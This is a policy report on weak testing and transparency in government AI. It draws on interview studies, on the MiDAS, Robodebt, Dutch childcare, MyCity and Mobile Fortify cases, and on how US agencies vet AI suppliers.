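An agency can fill in every box of an inventory entry without giving readers enough to assess the system. According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. But *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department and ICE failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency. The two judgements may rest on different criteria. For Mobile Fortify, its facial recognition app, ICE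 answered that it had "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gave no results.

Other countries' registers have the same weakness, because the number of entries doesn't show how complete a register is until somebody independently counts the systems in use. When the Netherlands Court of Audit did this in 2024, only 5% of the AI systems it counted, or about 22, were in the official register. The Dutch government was regularly using 120 systems, so at least 98 of those were missing. A similar check on the records that UK and Canadian departments publish would have to start from contracts, budgets and staff interviews, because the records don't show which systems were left out.

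## Interviews and surveys on why testing is skipped

An inventory can show that an agency has left a test unfinished or unreported, but not why. Researchers have asked officials, suppliers and auditors related questions, mostly in studies of how organisations buy, use or audit AI. Respondents gave six main reasons: too few skilled staff, no access to the supplier's model, unclear standards, models that change too fast, pressure to deploy, and no penalty for leaving tests undone.

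### Whom the researchers asked

Two of the studies cover US federal agencies. Brookings interviewed technologists about adopting AI, and GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) sets out the obstacles officials described.

Two more studies concern state and local government. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examines how cities buy AI. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 questions about a supplier's product. The GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments, created the form.

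The other studies deal with auditors. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues asked auditors about their tools in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed the auditing field in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). *Auditing Work* (2024) examines a New York City law that requires employers to have some hiring software audited for bias.

| Study | Who took part | How the researchers chose them |
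|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Current and former staff of eight federal agencies, in 11 interviews | Not stated |
| GAO | Officials at 12 federal agencies | Agencies that had publicly reported using or planning generative AI |
| Johnson and colleagues | 19 employees of seven cities | Personal contacts, then referrals; one other city declined |
| Kuehnert and colleagues | Nine people from suppliers, ten from the public sector | Coalition participants and agencies assessing or using AI |
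| Ojewale and colleagues | 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations, some of them government agencies | Personal contacts, then referrals |
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | 152 survey respondents, of whom 56 had taken part in an audit; ten interviews | Survey sent to 189 organisations; interviewees picked as leaders in the field |
| *Auditing Work* | 16 experts and auditors | 42 invitations, through published audits, contacts and referrals |

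None of these researchers took a random sample of systems and asked why nobody had tested them. The people who agreed to talk probably care more about testing than most of their colleagues. An office that bought a tool and never thought of testing it is unlikely to appear in any of the samples. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample leans towards large cities.

The respondents had reasons to favour some explanations over others. An official can blame a budget or a rule without criticising a colleague, and the agencies knew that GAO reports to Congress, which sets their budgets. Suppliers would rather cite competitors than poor results as their reason for avoiding tests, and auditors gain work if governments require more audits. The counts also show only how common an obstacle is, and one that 10 of 12 agencies mention may have stopped very few tests.

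### Too few skilled staff

Six of the 12 agencies told GAO that they had trouble attracting people with expertise in generative AI or training the staff they had. A privacy manager in one city told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked suppliers for a standard measure of how well a model fits the data, but didn't know what counted as a good score.

Job advertisements support the claim of a shortage. Brookings collected more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs, posted between January 2016 and March 2026, and found that just over 1,600 (about 3%) mentioned AI. Agencies posted 318 of these in 2024, during a hiring drive under President Biden, but have advertised only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. Some of the new recruits may have lost their jobs in the cuts of early 2025, because staff on probation are easier to dismiss, but Brookings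 could not establish how many.

Job listings are an imperfect measure of skills, since an agency can train its own staff, and an advertisement for a statistician may not mention AI. They also aren't evidence that the shortage is why tests are missing. An agency may need a specialist to attack the housing chatbot or design a sample of questions, but caseworkers are the best people to mark the answers. A lack of AI experts doesn't explain why nobody compared the answers with the benefit rules, though a lack of caseworkers might.

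Staff cuts can also affect checks after launch. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, who told a conference that October that "we just don't have the resources anymore" to keep a person in the loop. He was talking about supervising AI as it works, not testing it before launch. His conditions were that AI agents should have minimal privileges and that the agency should have a very good risk management framework and secure, continuously monitored networks. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop.

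Rojas is one official describing one department. If he is right, testing before launch becomes more important, because fewer people will be there to catch mistakes later. Network monitoring might detect an agent sending a claimant's file to a stranger, but it wouldn't detect a chatbot quoting the wrong savings limit.

### No access to the supplier's model

City employees told Johnson and colleagues that suppliers often refused to share their models, their training data or accuracy figures for different demographic groups. Many suppliers cited intellectual property. Suppliers also kept some products behind a paywall, so cities couldn't test them before signing a contract.

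Suppliers' own documents support this complaint. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and found no performance results in 21 of them, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a performance measure. Other suppliers gave a score, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test data. None reported results on a public dataset. The forms are voluntary and many are public, so suppliers may tell serious customers more in private.

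The suppliers gave two main explanations. They feared that competitors could use freedom of information laws to get whatever they wrote to a government, which explains why they keep their methods secret but not why they withhold error rates. Many also build on another company's model and can't see its training data, but this doesn't prevent a contractor from testing its own finished chatbot.

Outside auditors usually have less leverage than a paying customer. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies tend to give access only to people who will say nice things about the technology. Others feared prosecution under US computer crime law if they collected data without a company's permission. *Access Denied* (2025) cites earlier research that identified insufficient access as the main weakness of algorithm audits.

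Some testing is possible even with poor access. Four of the 19 city employees said they had evaluated systems on their own. One city's supplier of gunshot detectors provided no performance figures or advice on measuring performance, so the staff devised their own measures. Seven employees thought that monitoring and audits were the supplier's job. Yet one supplier wrote on its FactSheet that results "totally depend on the use case", which only the customer knows. Testing may not get done if each side expects the other to do it.

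### Unclear standards

One auditor whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed asked, "What are we auditing for?" Others found the available checklists too vague or too narrowly focused on fairness. City staff wanted someone to tell them what error rate was acceptable, but the groups that write purchasing guidance had deliberately left that choice to each city because cities accept different levels of risk.

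There is fairly strong evidence beyond testimony that auditors have plenty of advice about what to value but much less that they can run on a system. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools, of which 184 were for setting or managing standards. Only 8% of those 184 included any code or data, and 75 were statements of principles or similar documents. Ojewale and colleagues also cite *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which found that only 7% of respondents used a standardised framework for their overall audit procedure.

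Federal inventories show similar confusion about which systems need testing. Brookings found that two Justice Department offices had listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN. It predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has helped determine who is eligible for early release. Only one office called it high-impact, so the minimum practices would apply only there.

Vague standards are a better excuse for not testing a tool like PATTERN than for not testing the housing chatbot, because caseworkers can check the chatbot's answers against the benefit rules. The welfare agency could set its own pass mark for the chatbot, as OMB allows.

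### Models that change too fast

Officials at four agencies told GAO that the rapid development of generative AI made it harder to establish policies and practices, and six agencies had trouble keeping their rules on appropriate use up to date. Both findings concern writing policies, not repeating tests. Brundage and colleagues similarly write that standards take years to update while AI's abilities change within months.

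Release dates confirm that models change quickly. Z.ai, for example, replaced GLM-5.2 less than a month after CAISI published its assessment of the model. City employees also said that suppliers add AI features to software their cities already use. Nothing prompts a review because the cities aren't buying anything new. Some cities also couldn't switch the features off.

This is a poor reason to skip testing, though it does justify making tests easy to repeat. Caseworkers can reuse their 500 questions on each new version of the chatbot and update the answers when the benefit rules change.

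### Pressure to deploy

Official documents show that federal agencies are under pressure to use more AI. OMB's main memorandum has "Accelerating" in its title, and a July 2025 White House plan encourages faster adoption. It is much less clear whether this pressure has led agencies to skip tests. The technologists Brookings interviewed mostly described the opposite problem, a cautious culture in which they needed a supportive boss before they could experiment. But people who build new tools are likely to notice caution more than haste, so their accounts don't settle the question.

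In cities, the evidence points more to gaps in the purchasing process. Employees can often buy cheap software with a government payment card, or sign up for a free service, without the usual review. Johnson and colleagues checked the spending limits in the cities' purchasing handbooks, so this finding doesn't depend only on interviews. A low price doesn't mean low risk, because a free chatbot can mislead as many claimants as an expensive one.

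Some reviewers also lacked the power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards. In one city where approval was compulsory, a supplier told an IT director that basic performance information was "proprietary", and she refused to buy the product. This one case suggests that a reviewer's authority can matter as much as her technical skill.

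### No penalty for leaving it undone

When officials told GAO what obstacles they faced, they did not say that they skipped testing because they could. This is unsurprising, since saying so would mean admitting to ignoring a rule. The evidence for this reason comes mostly from auditors and documents.

New York's law, which took effect in July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor, with fines of $500 to $1,500 a day for violations. But employers largely decide for themselves whether their software "substantially" assists a hiring decision and therefore needs an audit. They must publish the results on their own websites but don't have to send them to the city, and they can keep using a tool even if the auditor finds it biased. The Ada Lovelace Institute could identify only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

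That count is stronger evidence than an interview, but it doesn't show that thousands of employers broke the law. According to *Auditing Work*, lobbying had narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. The law does have a penalty, so the bigger problems may be its narrow scope and the difficulty of detecting violations. The study is mainly about private employers, who may worry more about fines than a government agency would.

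Federal agencies face no fines under OMB's memorandum, and Brookings found required information missing for most of their deployed high-impact uses. In 2023, GAO told 15 agencies to correct their AI inventories. Its 2025 review covered nine of them, and all nine recommendations were still open that July. The lack of a penalty probably contributed to the delay, and a shortage of staff or the change of rules in April 2025 may have too.

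### The complaint that review is too heavy

Many officials say there is already too much review. Ten of the 12 agencies told GAO that existing federal policy, on matters such as privacy, might not suit generative AI or could make it harder to adopt. More agencies cited this obstacle than any other. Three agencies reported delays in buying AI products while they waited for authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services.

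Brookings describes several layers of approval. Besides FedRAMP, a system needs its own authorisation to operate, which follows a security assessment. Major changes usually trigger another assessment, and purchasing rules add more steps. If a developer updates its model every few months, an agency could spend much of its time getting permission to use a product it already has. During these delays, claimants who could have got a correct answer from a chatbot may have to wait for a caseworker.

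Some of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the outcome. Brookings drew partly on replies to a White House request for comments on regulatory reform, and such a request is likely to attract people who want fewer rules. GAO reports that the delays happened but not how long they lasted. But the government is already changing FedRAMP to speed up approvals and remove some of its more cumbersome requirements, so it evidently accepts part of the complaint.

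Rules can also hinder testing. If the welfare agency were federal and wanted to survey claimants about the chatbot's answers, it might first need OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which is meant to limit the burden of government forms. Approval can take six to nine months. Five agencies also told GAO that strict data security requirements might prevent them from researching generative AI in some areas of their work.

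The complaints are mainly about security, privacy and purchasing reviews. An agency can complete all of these without finding out whether its chatbot gives correct answers, which is what matters most to claimants. A tool can therefore wait months for approval and still go live without being tested for accuracy. Removing duplicate security checks would free some staff time, but agencies would still have to choose to spend it on testing.

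## Case reports of systems that failed in use

When a system fails badly enough to lead to a court case or an inquiry, the proceedings can reveal evidence that the agency would never volunteer, such as internal legal advice. Case reports are good at explaining how one failure happened, but they can't show how often government systems fail, because systems that work rarely lead to inquiries. They are also more likely to cover failures that people notice, such as false debt notices, than unnoticed ones like the housing chatbot's wrong answers.

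Of the five cases below, Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt followed fixed rules that people had written. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both a self-learning risk model and harsh rules that officials applied. New York's MyCity chatbot and the US immigration app Mobile Fortify rely on machine learning.

### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which outside contractors had built for about $47 million. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. One rule spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits could appear to have hidden wages.

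MiDAS sent multiple-choice questions to claimants' online accounts, which many people had stopped checking. If a claimant didn't reply within ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without anyone on staff looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first 22 months. According to a 2018 account in IEEE Spectrum, 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff involvement was therefore not a reliable safeguard. It may have prevented some mistakes, but the agency hadn't assigned cases at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

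Federal law required Michigan to offer a fair hearing to people whose claims it denied, but set no accuracy test for fraud software. Claimants and their lawyers discovered the problem through individual appeals. They sued in federal court in April 2015, newspapers covered the story that summer, and the state unemployment agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in August. Two months later, the US Labor Department reminded all states that a computer match alone doesn't establish fraud. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state settled for $20 million that year.

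A small trial before launch would almost certainly have caught the fault. If caseworkers had checked 20 of the software's findings by hand, they could have expected about 17 to be wrong. A red team would have added little, because the system failed on ordinary claimants without anyone trying to trick it.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's welfare department made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015 and went national in 2016, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If someone didn't supply payslips or other proof, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their actual income for every fortnight.

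Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then claims benefits for the other 13 and correctly reports no income. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits move in and out of work.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan to average people's income didn't comply with social security law, which required the government to have evidence of what a person earned in each fortnight. The proposal that went to ministers for approval left out this advice.

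Several outside checks came close to stopping it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in April 2017 that communication with the public had been poor, but he was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. His office checked whether the software followed its formula but not whether the formula gave the right answer. The royal commission later found that officials had misled his investigation. Also in 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in several cases that an average was not proof of a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, few people heard of the rulings.

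Litigation ended Australia's Robodebt scheme. Deanna Amato, whom the department had told to repay about A$2,750, went to the Federal Court. When officials finally checked her actual earnings, the debt fell to A$1.48. In November 2019, more than four years after the pilot began, the government conceded that her original debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts from income averages alone. In the class action that followed, the Federal Court (*Prygodicz v. Commonwealth*, 2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this.

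A trial on a few hundred people with known payslips would have exposed the averaging error. But it probably would not have prevented the harm, because officials went ahead despite a written warning. The trial could have made a difference only if its result had reached someone outside the department with the power to stop the launch.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications officials should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm whose inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority removed nationality from the model in 2018. The Dutch data protection regulator reported in 2020 that using nationality in the model had been unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million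 in 2021.

Officials used the model to select whom to examine, but not to set the punishment. They followed an all-or-nothing reading of the law. If a family received €10,000 in benefits and could not document the last €500 of its own contribution to the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. It also treated many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent wrongdoers, which ruled out an affordable repayment plan. Families lost homes and jobs, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

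The authority was warned early in this case too. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped. The Ombudsman called the authority's conduct too harsh and recommended compensation. One of the authority's own lawyers had reached much the same conclusion in a memo that March. The authority did not pay compensation at the time. Parents kept going to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

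A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws kept pursuing the issue. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the government, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

An auditor could have found the discrimination by reading the list of the model's variables, which included nationality. An outcome audit like the ones in Rotterdam and Amsterdam could have measured how much nationality affected the results. But even a perfectly fair model would have sent parents to officials who demanded €10,000 for a €500 gap. Those demands were the main cause of the harm, and an audit confined to the algorithm would have missed them.

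### Why rule-based systems matter to auditors

OMB's definition of AI excludes MiDAS and Robodebt because it leaves out systems that follow only human-defined rules, and a recital to the EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. If Michigan and Australia had been subject to those texts, they could have argued that the safeguards didn't apply. Canada's directive is broader and covers automated decisions whether they come from fixed rules or machine learning.

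Whether a system is rule-based or uses machine learning matters little to the people affected. An agency can go wrong with either by using data that don't measure what it needs to know, shifting the burden of proof onto claimants and removing the staff who would have noticed the errors. The rule-based cases also weaken the argument that AI escapes scrutiny mainly because it is hard to understand. Robodebt estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26, which is easy to understand, and it still ran for four years.

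### New York's MyCity chatbot

The MyCity chatbot is the real case most like the housing chatbot. New York City launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules, using a Microsoft service and the city's own web pages. Eight months earlier, the New York State Comptroller had reported in *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) that the city had no effective framework for governing its AI. The city released an action plan for responsible AI on the same day as the chatbot, so the plan's safeguards came too late to shape the launch.

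In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that New York City's chatbot for businesses told landlords they didn't have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, employers that they could take a share of workers' tips, and shops that they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. The journalists chose the questions themselves, so their tests didn't establish an error rate, but the questions were ordinary ones for a business to ask.

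Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong and kept the chatbot online as a pilot, with stronger warnings to users. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and announced that he would shut it down to save money. No court or regulator had ordered the shutdown, which he announced 27 months after the launch and 22 months after the exposé.

A city lawyer could probably have found the fault in an afternoon by asking the system 50 common questions. A red team would have found it too, but finding it didn't require posing as an attacker. After March 2024 the city had a test result but no rule for how many wrong answers were too many. A pass mark such as CDDO's provides such a rule.

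### Mobile Fortify

ICE officers use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph people they stop and look for a match in government databases. The app can also scan fingerprints and identity documents. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* labels the app high-impact and gives its start date as 20 May 2025, 47 days after OMB issued M-25-21. In the January 2026 version, eight months after officers began using the app, ICE listed every safeguard as some form of "in progress", including testing before deployment, operator training and an appeal process.

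ICE was not yet in breach, since OMB had given agencies until April 2026 to comply. But it was already unclear who was responsible for testing. ICE states in the same entry that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models, which belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and are supplied by NEC. Even if CBP had tested them thoroughly, its results might not apply to ICE's use. Biometric Update, in its account of a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago, reports that the face-matching service behind the app was built for ports of entry and went through years of pilots and privacy review there. A traveller at a counter stands still and faces the camera, which someone stopped in the street may not do.

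CBP's border safeguards for the public did not carry over to Mobile Fortify either. At the border, CBP had limited how long it kept data and let some US citizens opt out. According to an internal privacy analysis of Mobile Fortify, summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), people cannot decline a scan, officers may scan them regardless of citizenship, and photographs are kept for 15 years even if they match nobody.

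The size of the databases is a further reason to test. They hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people only once in a billion comparisons, and an officer scans someone who is not in the databases. If the search covered every image and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be

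1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,200,000,000 ≈ 70%

CBP may search much smaller sets of images, and it can raise the threshold for a match, so this is not an estimate of the app's real error rate, and nobody has published one. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes that WIRED counted 100,000 uses in the field by February 2026, so even an error rate of 1% would have meant about 1,000 wrong results.

404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* draws on a CBP official's testimony to describe how officers scanned a detained woman's face during an immigration raid and got two different names, both wrong. One case can't show how common such errors are, but it suggests an inexpensive test. Testers could photograph each of a few hundred volunteers several times, in poor light and at awkward angles, and count how often the app returns a different name for the same person. They wouldn't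 need to know who the volunteers are, because if one person gets two names, at least one must be wrong.

The harm from a wrong name depends on what officers do with it. The inventory describes the results as "possible matches", but ICE has called them a "definitive" determination of immigration status, according to 404 Media. In a letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), a coalition objects that the most recent known DHS policy did not allow facial recognition to be the sole basis for enforcement. That policy may no longer have applied, since WIRED found records showing that DHS approved the app after removing department-wide limits on facial recognition and dismantling its central privacy reviews. A red team that included experienced officers could have tested how officers treat matches by giving colleagues false ones and seeing how many they questioned.

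Lawfare argues that independent testing before deployment could have found problems with DHS's AI while they were still easy to fix. It cites the department's inspector general, who concluded that DHS had not done enough to show that its systems complied with the required practices. Both points are about DHS's AI in general. For Mobile Fortify, testing would probably have revealed unstable matches, but ICE already knew that the safeguards were unfinished because it had reported this itself.

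### Attempts to stop the app

The public learned of Mobile Fortify from a leaked email that 404 Media reported in June 2025, seven months before the app appeared in DHS's inventory. That September, nine Democratic senators urged ICE to stop using it. ICE kept using it, and *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes officers using the app during a large operation in Minnesota in early 2026. The article is an opinion piece. It cites a city estimate of 4,000 arrests but doesn't establish how many involved a face match.

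FedScoop found that the app was still in use when OMB's April deadline passed. Two months later, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE intended to give a face-scanning app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. It was unclear how local police would be trained or whether anyone could challenge a wrong match.

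Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security on 12 January 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged the "Biometric Scanning Policy" and other tactics in the government's immigration campaign in Chicago, which began in September 2025. The state and city gained access to evidence from a related case, but the two sides spent months disputing subpoenas and confidentiality, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

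On 30 November Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit for lack of standing, because the plaintiffs had not shown they were entitled to bring it. *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026) reports that many agents had left Illinois before the filing, and that Ellis found only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct". She said she did not condone the government's actions and gave the plaintiffs until 1 February 2027 to try again with narrower claims. The case had run for more than ten months without a ruling on whether the app is lawful or accurate. Eighteen months after the app's launch, there is no public sign that ICE has stopped using it.

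### What forced agencies to act

| System | Who exposed the fault | What ended or changed it | How long it took | Would a test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Claimants, lawyers, press | Agency stopped after a lawsuit | 22 months | Yes, a small trial |
| Robodebt | Claimants, lawyers, tribunal | Lawsuit | Over four years | Yes, but officials already had a legal warning |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, a lawyer, ombudsman, MPs, press | Political pressure, then a change in case law | Nationality in the model until 2018, harsh recovery until 2019 | The bias, yes; the harsh rules, only with a wider audit |
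| MyCity | Press | New mayor | 27 months | Yes, with ordinary questions |
| Mobile Fortify | Press, an official's testimony | Nothing so far | In use for 18 months | Probably, but ICE already knew that safeguards were unfinished |

Lawsuits have the best record of stopping these systems, because a court can force an agency to defend its method or concede. But they require a plaintiff with a clear injury, a lawyer and time. Amato had a debt notice that stated an amount. Illinois and Chicago had to show how scans of other people had harmed them. Someone detained after a false match would probably have a more direct claim, but would first need to learn that the app was the reason. The Dutch parents' long series of court defeats shows the risk of relying on judges alone.

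Journalists were often faster than courts and could work without legal standing. The Markup needed only a public web page to test MyCity. But publicity cannot compel a government to act, and MyCity stayed online for almost two years after its failures became widely known.

The ombudsmen in Australia and the Netherlands both investigated in 2017, well before courts or politicians stopped the practices. The Dutch ombudsman was right about the harm, but the tax authority did not act on his main recommendation. The Australian ombudsman did not address whether Robodebt was legal. Neither could order an agency to stop. The major inquiries came even later. Australia's royal commission reported more than three years after the government had abandoned Robodebt, so its value was in establishing who had known what.

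On paper, the US duty to discontinue is better than any of these. It doesn't depend on a victim, lawyer or journalist, and it gave agencies one year to comply, whereas Robodebt lasted more than four. It may have worked in some less prominent cases, such as at Veterans Affairs. But the agency that wants to keep the system also decides whether it complies. The officials behind Robodebt disregarded their own lawyers' advice, and it is hard to believe they would have reported themselves under a rule like OMB's.

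OMB's rules set no maximum error rate, so ICE could finish its impact assessment, train its officers, set up an appeal process and still use an app that gave one woman two wrong names. A court can still review whether her detention was lawful.

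## How governments vet AI suppliers

An agency has the most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract, while it can still buy from someone else. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a language model to a federal agency may have to satisfy up to five sets of requirements, depending on the purchase. The government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), administers three of them.

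| Gate | Evidence demanded | Who produces it | Who else checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security authorisation (FedRAMP) | Security plan, check of controls, attempted break-in | The supplier and an assessor it pays | FedRAMP's staff and the agency |
| Purchasing memorandum (M-25-22) | Market research, contract terms, preferably tests before award | The agency | Nobody routinely |
| "Unbiased AI" memorandum (M-26-04) | Usage policy, model documentation, a way to report bad answers | The supplier | The agency reads it |
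| GSA's platform tests | Scores on a set of performance tests | GSA | Nobody routinely |
| GSA's contract clause | Documentation, notices of changes and violations, access for testing | The supplier | The agency, if it decides to test |

### Security authorisation

Most commercial models reach federal agencies as cloud services, which normally have to go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The supplier first describes how it meets a list of NIST security controls, such as restricting access, encrypting data and keeping logs. The list has more than 300 items at the middle of three security levels. The supplier then pays an accredited assessor to check those controls, try to break into the service and write a report. FedRAMP's staff review the results, and an official at each agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

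This is second-party testing because the supplier pays the assessor, but the report's reviewers don't work for the supplier. None of the other four gates requires both an outside assessor and a government review. The assessor checks only security, not whether a chatbot's answers are right.

The US General Services Administration has been rebuilding FedRAMP, its programme for vetting cloud services, since 2025. In the new version, FedRAMP 20x, automated checks replace much of the written description, and AI chat services get priority. An automated check that encryption is switched on is better evidence than a written claim, but it doesn't show whether the supplier's staff would notice a break-in.

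### Two purchasing memoranda

In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda on the same day, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) summarises what OMB asks of agencies in M-25-22. Agencies should research the market and bring together people who understand contracts, technology, privacy and civil rights. They should also write contract terms on data, intellectual property and dependence on one supplier. OMB encourages agencies to test a product before they award the contract, but doesn't make the award conditional on the result. It wants independent evaluations to use test data that the supplier can't see.

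OMB's second purchasing memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order that President Trump signed that July. The order tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under M-26-04, a supplier has to provide its acceptable use policy, documentation such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, including the supplier's own bias tests, but OMB discourages it from demanding a model's weights and doesn't require an outside tester to confirm what the supplier provides.

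Neutrality is harder to test than truthfulness, because people disagree about which answers are neutral. An agency could at least test for consistency by asking the same question about politicians from different parties and comparing the answers. The journalists in Rotterdam did something similar when they changed only a person's recorded gender. M-26-04 doesn't require such a test.

### GSA's tests on its shared platform

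In August 2025, GSA opened USAi, a platform where federal agencies can use models from several companies. Officials told GAO that they repeatedly run the leading models through a set of performance tests, partly to find out whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. They also said they were testing reliability before awarding multiyear contracts.

Agencies therefore don't have to depend on the supplier's figures. But GSA also negotiates the deals and promotes the platform, so it has reasons to want the models to pass. GAO describes the testing but gives no scores. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet because the services vary so much.

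### What GAO found in 13 purchases

For the same review, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at GSA. It read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so this sample can't be used to estimate how common any problem is. The agencies signed all 44 by February 2025, two months before OMB issued M-25-22, so the review is better evidence of the problems OMB was trying to solve than of whether the memorandum works.

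Several agencies realized they needed to test AI tools only after they had lost the chance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for natural disasters. To meet a deadline, it ordered the tool through an existing contract, then found that the terms didn't let it require the supplier to test the tool after purchase. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot. GSA had not asked for the chatbot, so it had no requirements to test it against.

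Maven, a Defense Department programme that picks out potential targets in aerial and satellite images, began without well-defined requirements because officials wanted the technology quickly. They later found they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. They have since added performance measures to planned contracts. They also reported giving several companies small contracts to try out their products before committing to larger ones.

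In January 2023, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) retired an AI system it had bought to search veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. The system had not yet gone into full use, and officials had decided that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. They didn't write down any lessons, although VA was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

FEMA staff found that a model for assessing storm damage from the air struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but made no record for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere. FEMA renewed the arrangement for a year, though Homeland Security reported in February 2026 that it had retired the system.

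None of the four agencies required staff to record what they had learned from buying AI, so GAO recommended that each start requiring it, and all four agreed. The recommendation is modest because it wouldn't require agencies to test the AI they buy, though a shared file of contract terms would have helped FEMA's buyers.

### Three versions of a contract clause

GSA has since written standard terms for new contracts, in clause 552.239-7001. It published a first draft in March 2026 as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and a second in June. The final version became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The clause is a "class deviation", a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers can choose to add it to existing contracts.

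| | March draft | June draft | Mandatory from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general, including AI the contractor uses for the work | Language models that process government data | Language models the government is buying |
| Government's right to test | At any time, with its own benchmarks, on the system as deployed; supplier must provide tools | Same right; benchmarks stay secret unless the government penalises a supplier for bias | Same right; supplier must make "best efforts" to provide tools |
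| Documentation on request | Existing documents on logic, known biases, limits, performance and test methods | Exception for trade secrets | Still covers test methods for bias, but without a list of principles |
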